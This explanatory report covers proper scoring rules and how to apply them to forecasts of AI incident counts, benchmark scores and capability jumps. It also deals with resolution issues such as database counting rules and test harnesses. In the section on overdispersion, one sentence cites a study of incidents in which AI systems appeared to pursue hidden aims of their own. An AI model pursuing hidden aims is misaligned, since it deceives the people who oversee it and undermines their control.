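# Scoring forecasts of AI capability jumps and incident counts

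## What a scoring rule does, and what is forecast about AI

A scoring rule is a function that takes a probability forecast and the outcome and returns a number. Meteorologists devised the first such rules to judge statements like "a 70% chance of rain". Economists, epidemiologists and forecasting platforms now use them to compare and reward forecasters and to fit statistical models. Scoring rules are also needed to judge forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). People and models put probabilities on how many AI incidents a database will record in a year, how high the best score on a benchmark will go and when a capability will arrive. Who is judged to have forecast well depends partly on the scoring rule used.

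A probability forecast is a single number for a yes/no event and a whole distribution for a quantity. The forecaster may state the distribution as a curve, a handful of quantiles or a set of simulated values. A point forecast, such as "350 incidents", is the extreme case, with all the probability on one value. In this report, lower scores are better, as in most recent work, although some authors and platforms reverse the sign.

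### A rule that pays for exaggeration

The obvious way to score a forecast, by the probability it gave to what happened, can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, shows this with a die. A forecaster believes that a fair die will show a six with probability 1/6, about 17%. If she reports 17%, she scores 0.17 when the six comes up and 0.83 when it does not, for an average of 0.72. If she reports 5%, she scores 0.05 one time in six and 0.95 the other five times, for an average of 0.80. Reporting 0% would raise her average to 0.83.

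For any belief p and report q, the average reward under this rule is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q. This is a straight line in q, so the best report is 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) gives this result for both this rule and the absolute error |q − y|, which is equivalent on a yes/no event.

A scoring rule is proper if no forecaster can expect a better score by reporting something other than her belief. In symbols, let S(P, Q) be the average score of the forecast P when outcomes follow the distribution Q, where lower is better. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. A rule can be proper and still be of little use. For example, a rule that only scores whether the forecast was on the right side of 50% is proper, but it gives 51% and 99% the same score.

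An improper rule can strongly favor overconfidence when it is used on real forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, took 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with forecasts from five runs of a weather model. They turned each set of runs into a bell curve around its mean and varied the width of the curve as a multiple of the spread among the runs. That spread was too narrow, since actual errors were about 1.55 times what it suggested. Four proper rules gave their best average scores at widths between 1.62 and 2.41 times the spread. The die rule, applied to the height of the curve at the outcome, gave its best score at 0.05 times the spread. A curve that narrow implies near-certainty, even though the original spread already implied too much confidence.

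### The Brier score and the log score

Code the outcome y as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score of a report q is

(q − y)².

Brier (1950) proposed his scoring rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, he was the first to look for a rule under which forecasters could not improve their scores by reporting dishonestly. If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is p and reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which no report can change. The second is zero only when q = p, so reporting p gives the lowest expected score, which is the best one.

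The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened: −log q if the event occurs and −log(1 − q) if it does not. For a continuous quantity the probability density at the outcome takes the place of the probability. This rule is strictly proper as well. On the die, with every column written as a penalty, the expected scores are these:

| Reported chance of a six | One minus the probability of what happened | Brier score | Log score |
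|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17 | 0.17 | infinite |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 17% (the belief) | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The Brier and log scores diverge near certainty. A Brier score for a yes/no event never exceeds 1, while the log score has no upper limit. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% improves her log score by about 0.009 if she is right and worsens it by 2.3 if she is wrong. The same mistake worsens her Brier score by 0.02.

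scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of a software package, sets out a result that explains the gap. Imagine many users of a forecast, each of whom acts once the stated probability passes a personal threshold c, and who loses c through a false alarm and 1 − c through a missed event. Any proper rule for yes/no events is, technicalities aside, a weighted total of these users' losses. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score uses the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit towards 0 and 1, and so it counts heavily the users who care whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%. Both rules are in use: Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, works with the Brier score, and Metaculus builds its scores on the log score.

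Organisers may want to modify the log score to avoid infinite penalties. FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, capped the penalty at 10, and for some years it also gave credit for probability placed within a set distance of the outcome. Either change makes the rule improper, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*.

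### From one threshold to all of them

A forecast of a quantity contains a yes/no forecast at every threshold. Someone who states a distribution for next year's incident count has thereby stated a probability that the count will be at most 300, at most 301, and so on. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the Brier score of each of these statements and adds them up:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

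F(x) is the forecast probability that the value is at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers, the integral becomes a sum over the integers, called the ranked probability score (RPS).

Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 300 and 400 incidents, and the database records 380. Her threshold forecasts are certain and correct below 300 and from 400 upwards. For the 100 thresholds in between, her probability is 0.5 and the truth is 0 or 1, so each adds 0.25 to her CRPS, which comes to 25 incidents.

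A second formula gives the same number:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X'|,

where E denotes an average and X and X' are two independent draws from the forecast. In the example the draws lie on average 50 from the outcome and 50 from each other, and 50 − 25 = 25. To see why the formulas agree, note that the distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them. The chance that a threshold x separates X from y is (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² + F(x)(1 − F(x)), and the chance that it separates X from X' is 2F(x)(1 − F(x)). Adding up over all thresholds turns the first chance into E|X − y| and the second into E|X − X'|. Subtracting half the second from the first leaves the CRPS.

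The second formula is convenient when a forecast is a set of simulated values, since it needs only distances between values. For a point forecast, both draws equal the stated value m, so the last term is zero and the score is the absolute error |m − y|. In the example, a point forecast of 350 would have scored 30, in the same unit as the full distribution's score of 25.

Dropping the term ½E|X − X'| from the CRPS brings back the problem of the die. Brehmer and Gneiting show that the forecaster's best report is then a single point, the median of her distribution, however unsure she is. With the term, the CRPS is strictly proper for forecast distributions with finite means.

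### Forecasts given as quantiles

Many exercises ask for a few quantiles instead of a full curve. The quantile at level τ is the value q that the forecaster expects the outcome to stay below with probability τ. Its quantile score, also known as the pinball score, is

2τ(y − q) if y is above q, and 2(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below it.

If the stated 90% quantile is 400 incidents, the pinball score is 90 for an outcome of 450 and 10 for an outcome of 350. Forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the quantile they believe, because raising q by one unit adds 2(1 − τ) to the score when the outcome lies below q and subtracts 2τ when it lies above. These effects balance where the probability of an outcome below q is τ. The factor of 2 makes the pinball score, averaged over all levels from 0 to 1, equal the CRPS. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition left it out, so its scores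 are half as large.

Intervals work in much the same way. A central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α gets the interval score

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval).

An 80% interval from 300 to 400 costs 100 for its width. If the outcome is 420, the miss of 20 adds 10 × 20 = 200. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the absolute error of the median m:

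WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α/2) × IS] / (K + ½),

where the sum runs over the intervals. With these weights the WIS is the plain average of the pinball scores of all the quantiles involved, and hence an approximation to the CRPS. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered epidemic forecasts from many teams, asked for a median and 11 intervals, 23 quantiles in all. When Bracher and colleagues scored 26 influenza models both ways, the WIS from 23 quantiles and the CRPS agreed almost perfectly.

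The log score has no comparable shortcut. An organiser who has only quantiles would have to guess the density between them and beyond the outermost ones. The second guess matters more, because outcomes beyond the outermost quantiles tend to dominate an average log score, and it could determine the ranking.

### Credit for a near miss

The log score is a local rule, meaning that it depends only on the probability or density assigned to the actual outcome. With more than two possible outcomes, it is essentially the only proper local rule. The CRPS, the RPS and the WIS are distance-sensitive, meaning that they also reward probability placed close to the outcome.

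An example from scoringrules with three ordered categories shows the difference. Let the categories be few, some and many incidents, and let the outcome be "many". If one forecaster was certain of "few" and another of "some", the log score gives both an infinite penalty. The RPS gives the first a 2 and the second a 1, because the second was only one category off. The Brier score, extended to several categories by adding the squared errors over all of them, gives both a 2. It is not local, since it depends on how the forecaster spread the rest of her probability, but like the log score it does not depend on the order of the categories.

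The two families can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, far above what either predicted. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, while forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. Both scores are written here as penalties, so lower is better. F has the better log score, 9.37 against 9.69, because its wider spread left slightly more probability at 190. The WIS favors G, at 87.8 against 103.9 for F, because G's quantiles were closer to the outcome. If the count were hospital beds, a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have fallen far short with either forecast, but by less with G (128 beds) than with F (118).

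Bracher and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer distance-sensitive scores where outcomes are hard to predict and decisions depend on them. They grant that the log score may be the better choice if a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences. In their influenza data, two of the 26 models had fairly accurate centres but tails that were too thin. These two did well on the CRPS and the WIS but exceptionally badly on the log score. The best three models were the same under every rule.

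Under any proper scoring rule, a forecaster who reports the true distribution will come first in the long run. But as Waghmare and Ziegel stress, imperfect forecasters can rank differently under different proper rules, even with unlimited data. Propriety therefore does not settle such disputes, and whoever runs the exercise has to decide which errors matter.

### What people forecast about AI

The quantities at issue in AI forecasting are of six kinds:

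- A count, such as the number of incidents that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, adds in a calendar year. It takes whole values from zero upwards.
- A bounded percentage, such as the best model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of interactive puzzles. It cannot pass 100.
- A positive duration, such as the 50% time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time.
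- An index with an arbitrary zero, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Differences between two values carry information, but "10% higher" means nothing, just as with degrees Celsius.
- A sum of money, such as OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of a year.
- A date, such as the day on which a developer first announces a system that meets a published definition of general AI. That day may never come.

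A capability jump is a rise in a capability measure that is much larger than its recent trend implies for the same period. For example, if an index has been gaining about 12 points a year and then gains 12 in a single quarter, that quarter contains a jump. For forecasters who extrapolate the trend, a jump falls far out in the upper tail of their distributions, like the 190 in the example of the two counts. Local and distance-sensitive rules are most likely to disagree about outcomes that far out.

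No single rule works unchanged for all of these quantities, because a distance-sensitive score depends on the unit and scale of the quantity being forecast. An error of 10 may mean ten incidents, ten percentage points just below a ceiling, ten hours on a time horizon of twelve hours or two hundred, or ten days on a date that has not yet arrived.

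## Fixing the quantity before anyone forecasts it

Every scoring rule takes the outcome as given, but two careful people can arrive at different numbers for the same AI incident count or benchmark result. Cybernews researchers found 346 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, according to the trade magazine Voice&Data (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives 362 for the same database and year. If one forecaster had predicted 345 and another 365, the first would have the smaller absolute error under the lower count (1 against 19), and the second would have the smaller error under the higher count (3 against 17).

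### Which database, and what it counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors, who review reports that anyone may submit. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to pick events out of the news. According to Stanford HAI, the monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the database recorded for all of 2025.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm; and unrelated events. Another model compares each new case with the ten most similar ones on file and merges those that match. The monitor adds further articles to their event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to form a separate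 event, so a story that returns to the news, say when a trial opens, may count twice. The OECD adopted this method in November 2024 and then began to reclassify older records with it, so base rates from an earlier download may no longer apply.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. A software weakness that nobody has exploited is an "issue", not an incident. A report is a source document, and one incident can have many. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice becomes another report on the same incident. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*).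 The answer to a question about "AI incident reports" is therefore more than four times as large as the answer to one about incidents.

Editors also decide how finely to divide events. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 108 incidents that the database added from November 2025 to January 2026. One covers at least 19 times that Waymo's driverless cars passed stopped school buses, and another covers a scam with 5,000 Swedish victims, while scams that impersonated Elon Musk take up five entries. Under the guide, a coordinated campaign may be one incident, but distinct victims, dates or countries usually justify separate ones. Editors may also record both a campaign and single events within it. If the same system causes similar harm in a similar way again, they may file the new event as a "variant" of the old one.

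These rules can change while a question is open. The editors of the AI Incident Database describe them as a "growing rule set", and Atherton and McGregor issued the second version of their guide on 1 October 2026. Any count for 2026 therefore spans both versions, although much of the new text describes existing practice.

### The date of the event and the day of the count

A yearly count can cover the incidents that happened in that year or the incidents that entered the database in it. The event dates in Atherton's list show how far apart the two can be:

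| Date of the event | Incidents added, November 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 12 |
| January to October 2025 | 33 |
| November and December 2025 | 49 |
| January 2026 | 13 |
| No date | 1 |

Forty-five of the 108 additions were incidents that had happened before the three months began, one of them in 2020. A count by entry date is nearly final when the period closes, but it partly measures how fast the editors work. If they clear a backlog in March, the count for March jumps. A count by event date is closer to what most readers have in mind, but it can keep growing for years.

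Late entries may explain why the two totals for 2025, 346 and 362, differ by 16. If incident numbers run in order of entry, at least 17 incidents dated 2025 entered the database on or after 3 January 2026. Different counting rules could also explain the gap.

The 2024 figure is probably out of date too. Stanford HAI still gives 233 incidents, as in its 2025 edition, and warns in a footnote that totals for past years keep changing. Atherton's 108 additions include seven incidents from 2024, so the live total for that year is now higher than the 233 counted in early 2025, unless the editors removed or merged at least as many. However, the old figure may be better for calculating growth. If Stanford HAI took both counts equally soon after the end of the year, there was the same amount of time to add incidents for each year, and the 55% rise from 233 to 362 is a fair comparison. Comparing 362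 with an updated 2024 total would then understate the growth.

How long to wait before taking the count depends on the kind of incident. For 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles, Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. A few very late reports can raise a mean like this. An organiser would do better to check how much the counts for earlier years grew after three, six and twelve months, and to take the final count when few additions are still expected. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date of the copy they use, because the live site keeps changing.

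Counts can also fall when editors merge duplicates or remove an incident because later evidence undermines the claim that AI was involved. After a merge, the retired number points to the surviving record, so the highest incident number is not a count of incidents. Questions about a single company carry a further risk, because its tally can change when editors merge two entries for the same company.

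Editors set the event date to the day of the harmful event or, for a longer episode, the day harm first occurred. If they cannot establish that day, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the date of the first public report. They may therefore date a December incident to the following year if they cannot establish when it happened.

### More incidents or more reporting

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a raw incident count combines: how much people use AI systems, how often a given amount of use causes harm, and how likely a harmful event is to be recorded. The count is roughly the product of the three. If use doubles, harm per use falls by a fifth and the chance of a record rises by a quarter, the count doubles (2 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 2) even though each use has become safer.

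Autonomous vehicles may be spreading while getting safer per mile, an example McGregor (2026) uses in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop of the US standards institute NIST. California requires companies testing these vehicles to report collisions and also has records of the miles driven, so an organiser can ask forecasters to predict collisions per million miles. Few other harms come with such a measure of use. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to approximate use by the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, and media attention by Google searches. They concluded that models built on such data cannot determine the risk by themselves and should inform a panel of experts. McGregor thinks estimating current incidents from incomplete reports is possible but "super hard".

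Shifts in media attention also affect counts by category. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that the share of coverage rises for some themes, falls for others and fluctuates for the rest. If a forecaster correctly predicts more deepfake incidents next year, the increase may reflect more fraud or only more news coverage, and statistical models fitted to past counts also have trouble separating the two. For most harms, then, a scorable question has to be about recorded incidents. Scores on such a question measure how well forecasters predict the record, and are weaker evidence of how well they understand the risk.

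### Benchmarks: the problems and the set-up

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. It started in July 2025 with 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Someone who forecast in 2025 the best score at the end of 2026 needs to know which problems count. The question writer could specify the original 50, use the version current on the closing day, or cancel the question if the set changes.

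The source of the score can also change the answer. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives 98%. A question asking whether the model reached 98% would resolve as yes only if it used OpenAI's figure.

The test set-up can make a much larger difference. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that presents the puzzles to the model and passes its moves back. The lower score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which favors no provider and is the foundation's basis for comparing models. The higher score comes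 from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works with.

Now take the question "Will any model score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026?" These are the Brier scores of two forecasters:

| Stated probability | If only the Standard harness counts (no) | If either harness counts (yes) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
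| 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The two forecasters could agree completely about the model and disagree only about how the organiser will read the question. The ambiguity also affects point forecasts of the score itself, since a forecast of 65% is off by 2.3 percentage points under one reading and by 34.9 under the other.

Some published values, especially METR's time horizons, are estimates with wide margins of error. For these, the question text should specify the central estimate as the value used for scoring.

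### The format of the answer

The organiser also chooses the form in which people answer. This choice limits which scoring rules are available later:

| Format | What it loses | Rules it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | Nothing, if people can state one | All |
| Bins | Position within a bin, and distance beyond the last one | Log score, Brier score and RPS over the bins |
| Five quantiles | The shape between them and everything beyond the outermost two | Pinball score, WIS |
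| Samples | Rare outcomes, unless there are many samples | CRPS and RPS, and the log score after smoothing |
| Yes/no threshold | Everything except the probability at one value | Brier score, log score |

A yes/no question is the easiest to answer, but its score is the most sensitive to small revisions in the count. If a forecaster gives 90% to "more than 350 incidents in 2025", her Brier score is 0.81 with a count of 346 and 0.01 with a count of 362. The CRPS of a full distribution can differ by at most 16 between these two counts, because it never changes by more than the outcome does. A threshold can also stop being useful before the year ends. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, noted that incidents in the ten months to October 2025 had already surpassed the total for 2024. The question "Will there be more incidents than in 2024?" was practically settled with two months to go, and forecasters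 got no credit on it for expecting 362 rather than 250.

Grouping counts into bins keeps some revisions from changing scores. With bins of 300 to 399 and 400 to 499, the dispute between 346 and 362 would not affect anyone's score, but a dispute between 399 and 401 would. An open top bin of "500 or more" treats 510 and 5,000 alike, which is a serious problem if the purpose is to find out who foresaw a jump.

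Reducing a forecast to five quantiles loses little information near the centre but more in the tails. Take a bell-shaped forecast with a mean of 350 and a standard deviation of 50, given as its 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. If the outcome is 350, the WIS is 11.9 and the CRPS of the full curve is 11.7. If the outcome is 500, the scores are 122.8 and 121.8. But two forecasters can submit the same five quantiles even if one sees a 5% chance of more than 1,000 incidents and the other sees none, and they will then get the same score whatever happens.

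Samples suit forecasters who run simulations, but a set of 100 draws has a 37% chance of missing an outcome that has a 1% probability. The CRPS formula also penalises small sets when it averages over all pairs of m draws, including each draw paired with itself. This understates the spread of the forecast and raises the expected score by E|X − X'|/(2m). For the bell curve above, the increase is 2.8 incidents with 10 draws and 0.03 with 1,000. An organiser can remove the penalty by dividing the sum over pairs by m(m − 1) instead of m², or can require the same large number of draws from everyone.

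Evaluators can apply any scoring rule to a full distribution, but few people can draw one by hand. Most choose from the shapes the software offers, so the tails of the forecast may reflect those options more than the forecaster's beliefs.

### A checklist for the question text

A usable question about incidents might read: "How many incidents with an incident date in 2027 will be in the first full export that the AI Incident Database publishes on or after 1 July 2028, counting each surviving incident number once and leaving out issues, variants and undated records?" The full text should cover these points:

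- **Source:** Name the database or benchmark and its version, and say what happens if the rules or the problems change.
- **Unit:** Say whether incidents or reports count, and how to treat hazards, variants and duplicates.
- **Period:** Choose between event date and entry date, and provide for records without a date.
- **Freeze:** Name the day on which the organiser saves a copy, and rule out later corrections.
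- **Rate:** If the question is about risk and not about records, name the denominator and who publishes it.
- **Set-up:** For a benchmark, name the harness, who must run or verify the test, any limit on attempts or cost, and the rounding.
- **Answer:** Fix the bin edges, quantile levels or number of samples together with the scoring rule.
- **Fallback:** Say who decides unclear cases, which source replaces one that disappears, and when the organiser cancels the question.

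## Scoring a count

Once the question text is settled, forecasters assign a probability to each possible count, and most take these probabilities from a standard distribution. The choice of distribution matters as much as the choice of scoring rule, because it determines how much probability goes to unexpected counts.

### Distributions for counts

The simplest option is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a known average rate. With mean μ, it gives a count of k the probability e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. The mean determines the whole forecast, including the variance, which equals the mean. A Poisson forecast with a mean of 350 incidents a year has a standard deviation of about 19 and puts 90% of its probability between roughly 320 and 380.

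The Poisson spread is far too narrow for AI incidents. A Poisson forecast that 2025 would repeat the 233 incidents of 2024 would have missed Stanford HAI's count of 362 by more than eight standard deviations. The Poisson spread only covers chance variation around a known rate, and nobody knows next year's rate. If a forecaster considers rates of 300 and 400 equally likely, her variance is 350 from chance plus 2,500 from the unknown rate. Her standard deviation is therefore 53, compared with 19 for a Poisson forecast with a rate of 350.

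The rate of recorded incidents also changes within a year, along with use, reporting and media attention. Incidents cluster too, because one new tool or fraud scheme can produce several entries. Both effects push the variance above the mean, which statisticians call overdispersion. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), for example, covers 152 days of incidents in which AI systems appeared to pursue hidden aims of their own. Around their trend, the daily counts had 1.8 times the variance that a Poisson model allows. If there were no real trend, the chance of seeing so strong an increase would be below one in a billion under the Poisson model, but 0.6% under a model that allowed for the extra variance.

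Counting reports instead of incidents adds dispersion. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news archives, groups 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents, an average of 4.87 each. About 30% of the incidents have a single report, and 3.5% have more than 20. Even if incidents followed a Poisson distribution and each had exactly 4.87 reports, the variance of the report count would be 4.87 times its mean, and uneven coverage makes the variance larger.

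The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution. Moore, Rosato and Maskell (2022), in *Refining Epidemiological Forecasts with Simple Scoring Rules*, use it for COVID-19 deaths, hospital admissions and calls to a health line. It gives a count of k the probability

C(k + φ − 1, k) × (μ/(μ + φ))^k × (φ/(μ + φ))^φ,

where μ is the mean and C stands for the binomial coefficient. The variance is μ + μ²/φ, which is always larger than the mean. A small φ means a lot of dispersion, and as φ grows the distribution approaches the Poisson. One way to arrive at it is to start from a Poisson distribution and let the rate itself vary. With μ = 350 and φ = 49, the variance is 2,850, the same as for the forecaster who was unsure between 300 and 400. Some authors work with α = 1/φ instead, as in *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals*, so an organiser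 who collects parameters must say which convention applies.

Counts for a single month or category are often zero. Zero-inflated distributions add an extra chance of zero, for periods when the event could not happen or nobody was recording it. But a large share of zeros does not by itself justify using such a distribution. Abraham and colleagues' data contained 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents over 128 months, and 57% of the months had none. The mean was 0.59 incidents a month, and a plain Poisson distribution with that mean gives a 56% chance of zero incidents in a month.

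Bell curves work for counts in the hundreds, but near zero they assign probability to negative counts. In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) applied a standard time-series model to software vulnerability sightings, which are rare and come in bursts, and it occasionally forecast fewer than zero sightings.

### One example under four rules

Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, set out the scoring rules that are now standard for counts. To compare four of them, suppose that two forecasters both expect 10 deepfake incidents next month. One reports a Poisson distribution with mean 10, which has a standard deviation of 3.2. The other reports a geometric distribution with mean 10, which is the negative binomial with φ = 1. It gives a count of k the probability (1/11) × (10/11)^k and has a standard deviation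 of 10.5. These are their scores if the count turns out to be 10 or 40:

| Rule | Poisson, outcome 10 | Geometric, outcome 10 | Poisson, outcome 40 | Geometric, outcome 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 2.08 | 3.35 | 28.2 | 6.2 |
| Quadratic score | −0.160 | −0.022 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| RPS | 0.73 | 2.47 | 28.2 | 25.2 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | 2.30 | 4.70 | 92.3 | 12.9 |

All four rules favor the Poisson forecast when the count is 10 and the geometric forecast when it is 40, but by very different margins. The Poisson forecast scores 28.2 under two rules when the count is 40, but this is a coincidence, because only the RPS is measured in incidents.

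### The log score

For a count, the log score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the forecast probability of the exact outcome y. For an outcome of 10, the Poisson forecast assigned a probability of 12.5% and the geometric forecast 3.5%. For an outcome of 40, the Poisson forecast assigned about 1 in 1.8 trillion and the geometric forecast about 1 in 500.

The geometric forecast thus gave the outcome 3.6 billion times as much probability as the Poisson forecast did. The natural logarithm of 3.6 billion is 22, which is the gap in the table. The Poisson probability falls faster as the count rises. Near 40, each additional incident divides the Poisson probability by about 4 and the geometric probability by 1.1.

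The log score can be infinite when a forecast consists of simulated counts and the organiser estimates p(y) as the share of simulations that equal y, because that share may be zero. The chance that no draw from the geometric forecast equals 40 is 13% with 1,000 draws and 82% with 100. With yearly totals, the problem can arise even when the outcome is the forecast's most likely value. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 50, that value has a probability of only 0.8%, and 45% of the time none of 100 draws will equal it.

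Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, suggest two ways to avoid giving the observed count y a probability of zero. The forecaster can smooth the simulated counts into a curve. Or, if each simulation run first draws a rate and then a Poisson count, she can average the Poisson probability of y over the simulated rates, which never gives zero. Platforms can also set a minimum probability for each value, as Metaculus does.

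### The quadratic score

The quadratic score is

−2p(y) + Σ p(k)²,

where the sum runs over all possible counts. Adding 1 gives the Brier score over many categories, with every whole number as its own category. Like the log score, it rewards probability on the exact outcome. The sum also penalises concentration, so a forecaster who is wrong loses less if she spread her probability widely.

This rule cannot produce an infinite penalty, but it gives little information about forecasts that were badly wrong. The Poisson forecast scores 0.090 whether the outcome is 40, 400 or 4,000. At 40, the geometric forecast scores better by 0.046, of which 0.042 comes from its being less concentrated and only 0.004 from the probability it gave to 40. For yearly totals, where no single number has more than about a 1% chance, all the scores are close to zero. The spherical score, −p(y) divided by the square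 root of Σ p(k)², has much the same strengths and weaknesses.

### The ranked probability score

The RPS, which adds up the squared errors at every whole-number threshold, also rewards probability near the outcome. *Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models*, which compares forecasts of West Nile virus cases, gives this as its reason for preferring the RPS to the log score. It also allows forecasts of fractional counts, such as 2.5 cases, which a distance-based rule can handle.

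At an outcome of 40, the two forecasts' RPS values differ by only 3 incidents, because no single threshold can add more than 1 to the score, however confident the forecaster was. For example, the Poisson forecast gave a 99.99999% probability that the count would be at most 30, and the geometric forecast gave 95%. The count exceeded 30, so this threshold adds 1.00 to the Poisson forecast's score and 0.90 to the geometric forecast's. The log score penalizes the Poisson forecast's extra confidence far more heavily.

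The other formula for the RPS, the average distance from a draw to the outcome minus half the average distance between two draws, leads to the same conclusion. With an outcome of 40, the average distance to the outcome is 30.0 under the Poisson forecast and 30.4 under the geometric one. The deductions for spread are 1.8 and 5.2, respectively. The geometric forecast therefore scores better at 40 because its deduction for spread is larger.

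The rules also differ in how they penalise a wrong choice of distribution over many months. Reporting the Poisson distribution when counts are geometric worsens the log score by an average of 3.1, while reporting the geometric when counts are Poisson worsens it by 0.8. The RPS worsens by 1.05 incidents in both cases, because the expected loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two cumulative distributions, which is the same whichever one is correct. Only the log score penalises the overconfident Poisson forecast more heavily, which suits an organiser who considers overconfidence the worse fault.

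The main weakness of the RPS is that it grows with the size of the counts. If an exercise adds up scores for a category with 5 incidents a month and another with 500, the larger category will dominate the total. Scoring the logarithms of the counts changes how much each category contributes.

### The Dawid–Sebastiani score

The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the forecast:

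2 log σ + ((y − μ)/σ)².

The squared term penalises outcomes many standard deviations from the forecast mean, and 2 log σ penalises a large forecast standard deviation. If the outcome has mean m and standard deviation s, the expected score is 2 log σ + (s² + (m − μ)²)/σ². This is lowest at μ = m and σ = s, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the mean and standard deviation they believe. The rule is useful when a forecaster can state a mean and a variance but not a full distribution.

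The Dawid–Sebastiani score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the forecast's mean and variance. Suppose a third forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the database stops recording and the count is zero, and otherwise expects a Poisson count with mean 20. Her forecast has a mean of 10 and a variance of 110, like the geometric one, so the two always get the same Dawid–Sebastiani score. Their log scores differ: hers is 11.2 against 6.2 for the geometric forecast if the count is 40, and 0.7 against 2.4 if it is zero.

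The formula comes from the log score of a bell curve. inlabru's *Prediction scores*, the documentation of a statistics package, warns that skewed distributions therefore affect it. A Poisson distribution with mean 10 has a longer right tail than left. At an outcome of 40, a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would get a log score of 47, compared with 28.2 for the Poisson forecast. The Dawid–Sebastiani score penalizes the forecaster as if she had reported the bell curve. The score is useless for forecasts with infinite variance.

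Held and Meyer found such disagreements when they compared five methods for forecasting influenza-like illness in Switzerland up to 30 weeks ahead. The hhh4 model had the second-best Dawid–Sebastiani score but the worst log score. The glarma model's mean forecasts had the smallest errors, but it had the worst Dawid–Sebastiani score, which they attribute to forecasts that were far too wide. Simple historical averages did best on both scores. The comparison covers only four seasons, so the order of the models could easily change. Held and Meyer recommend calculating several scores.

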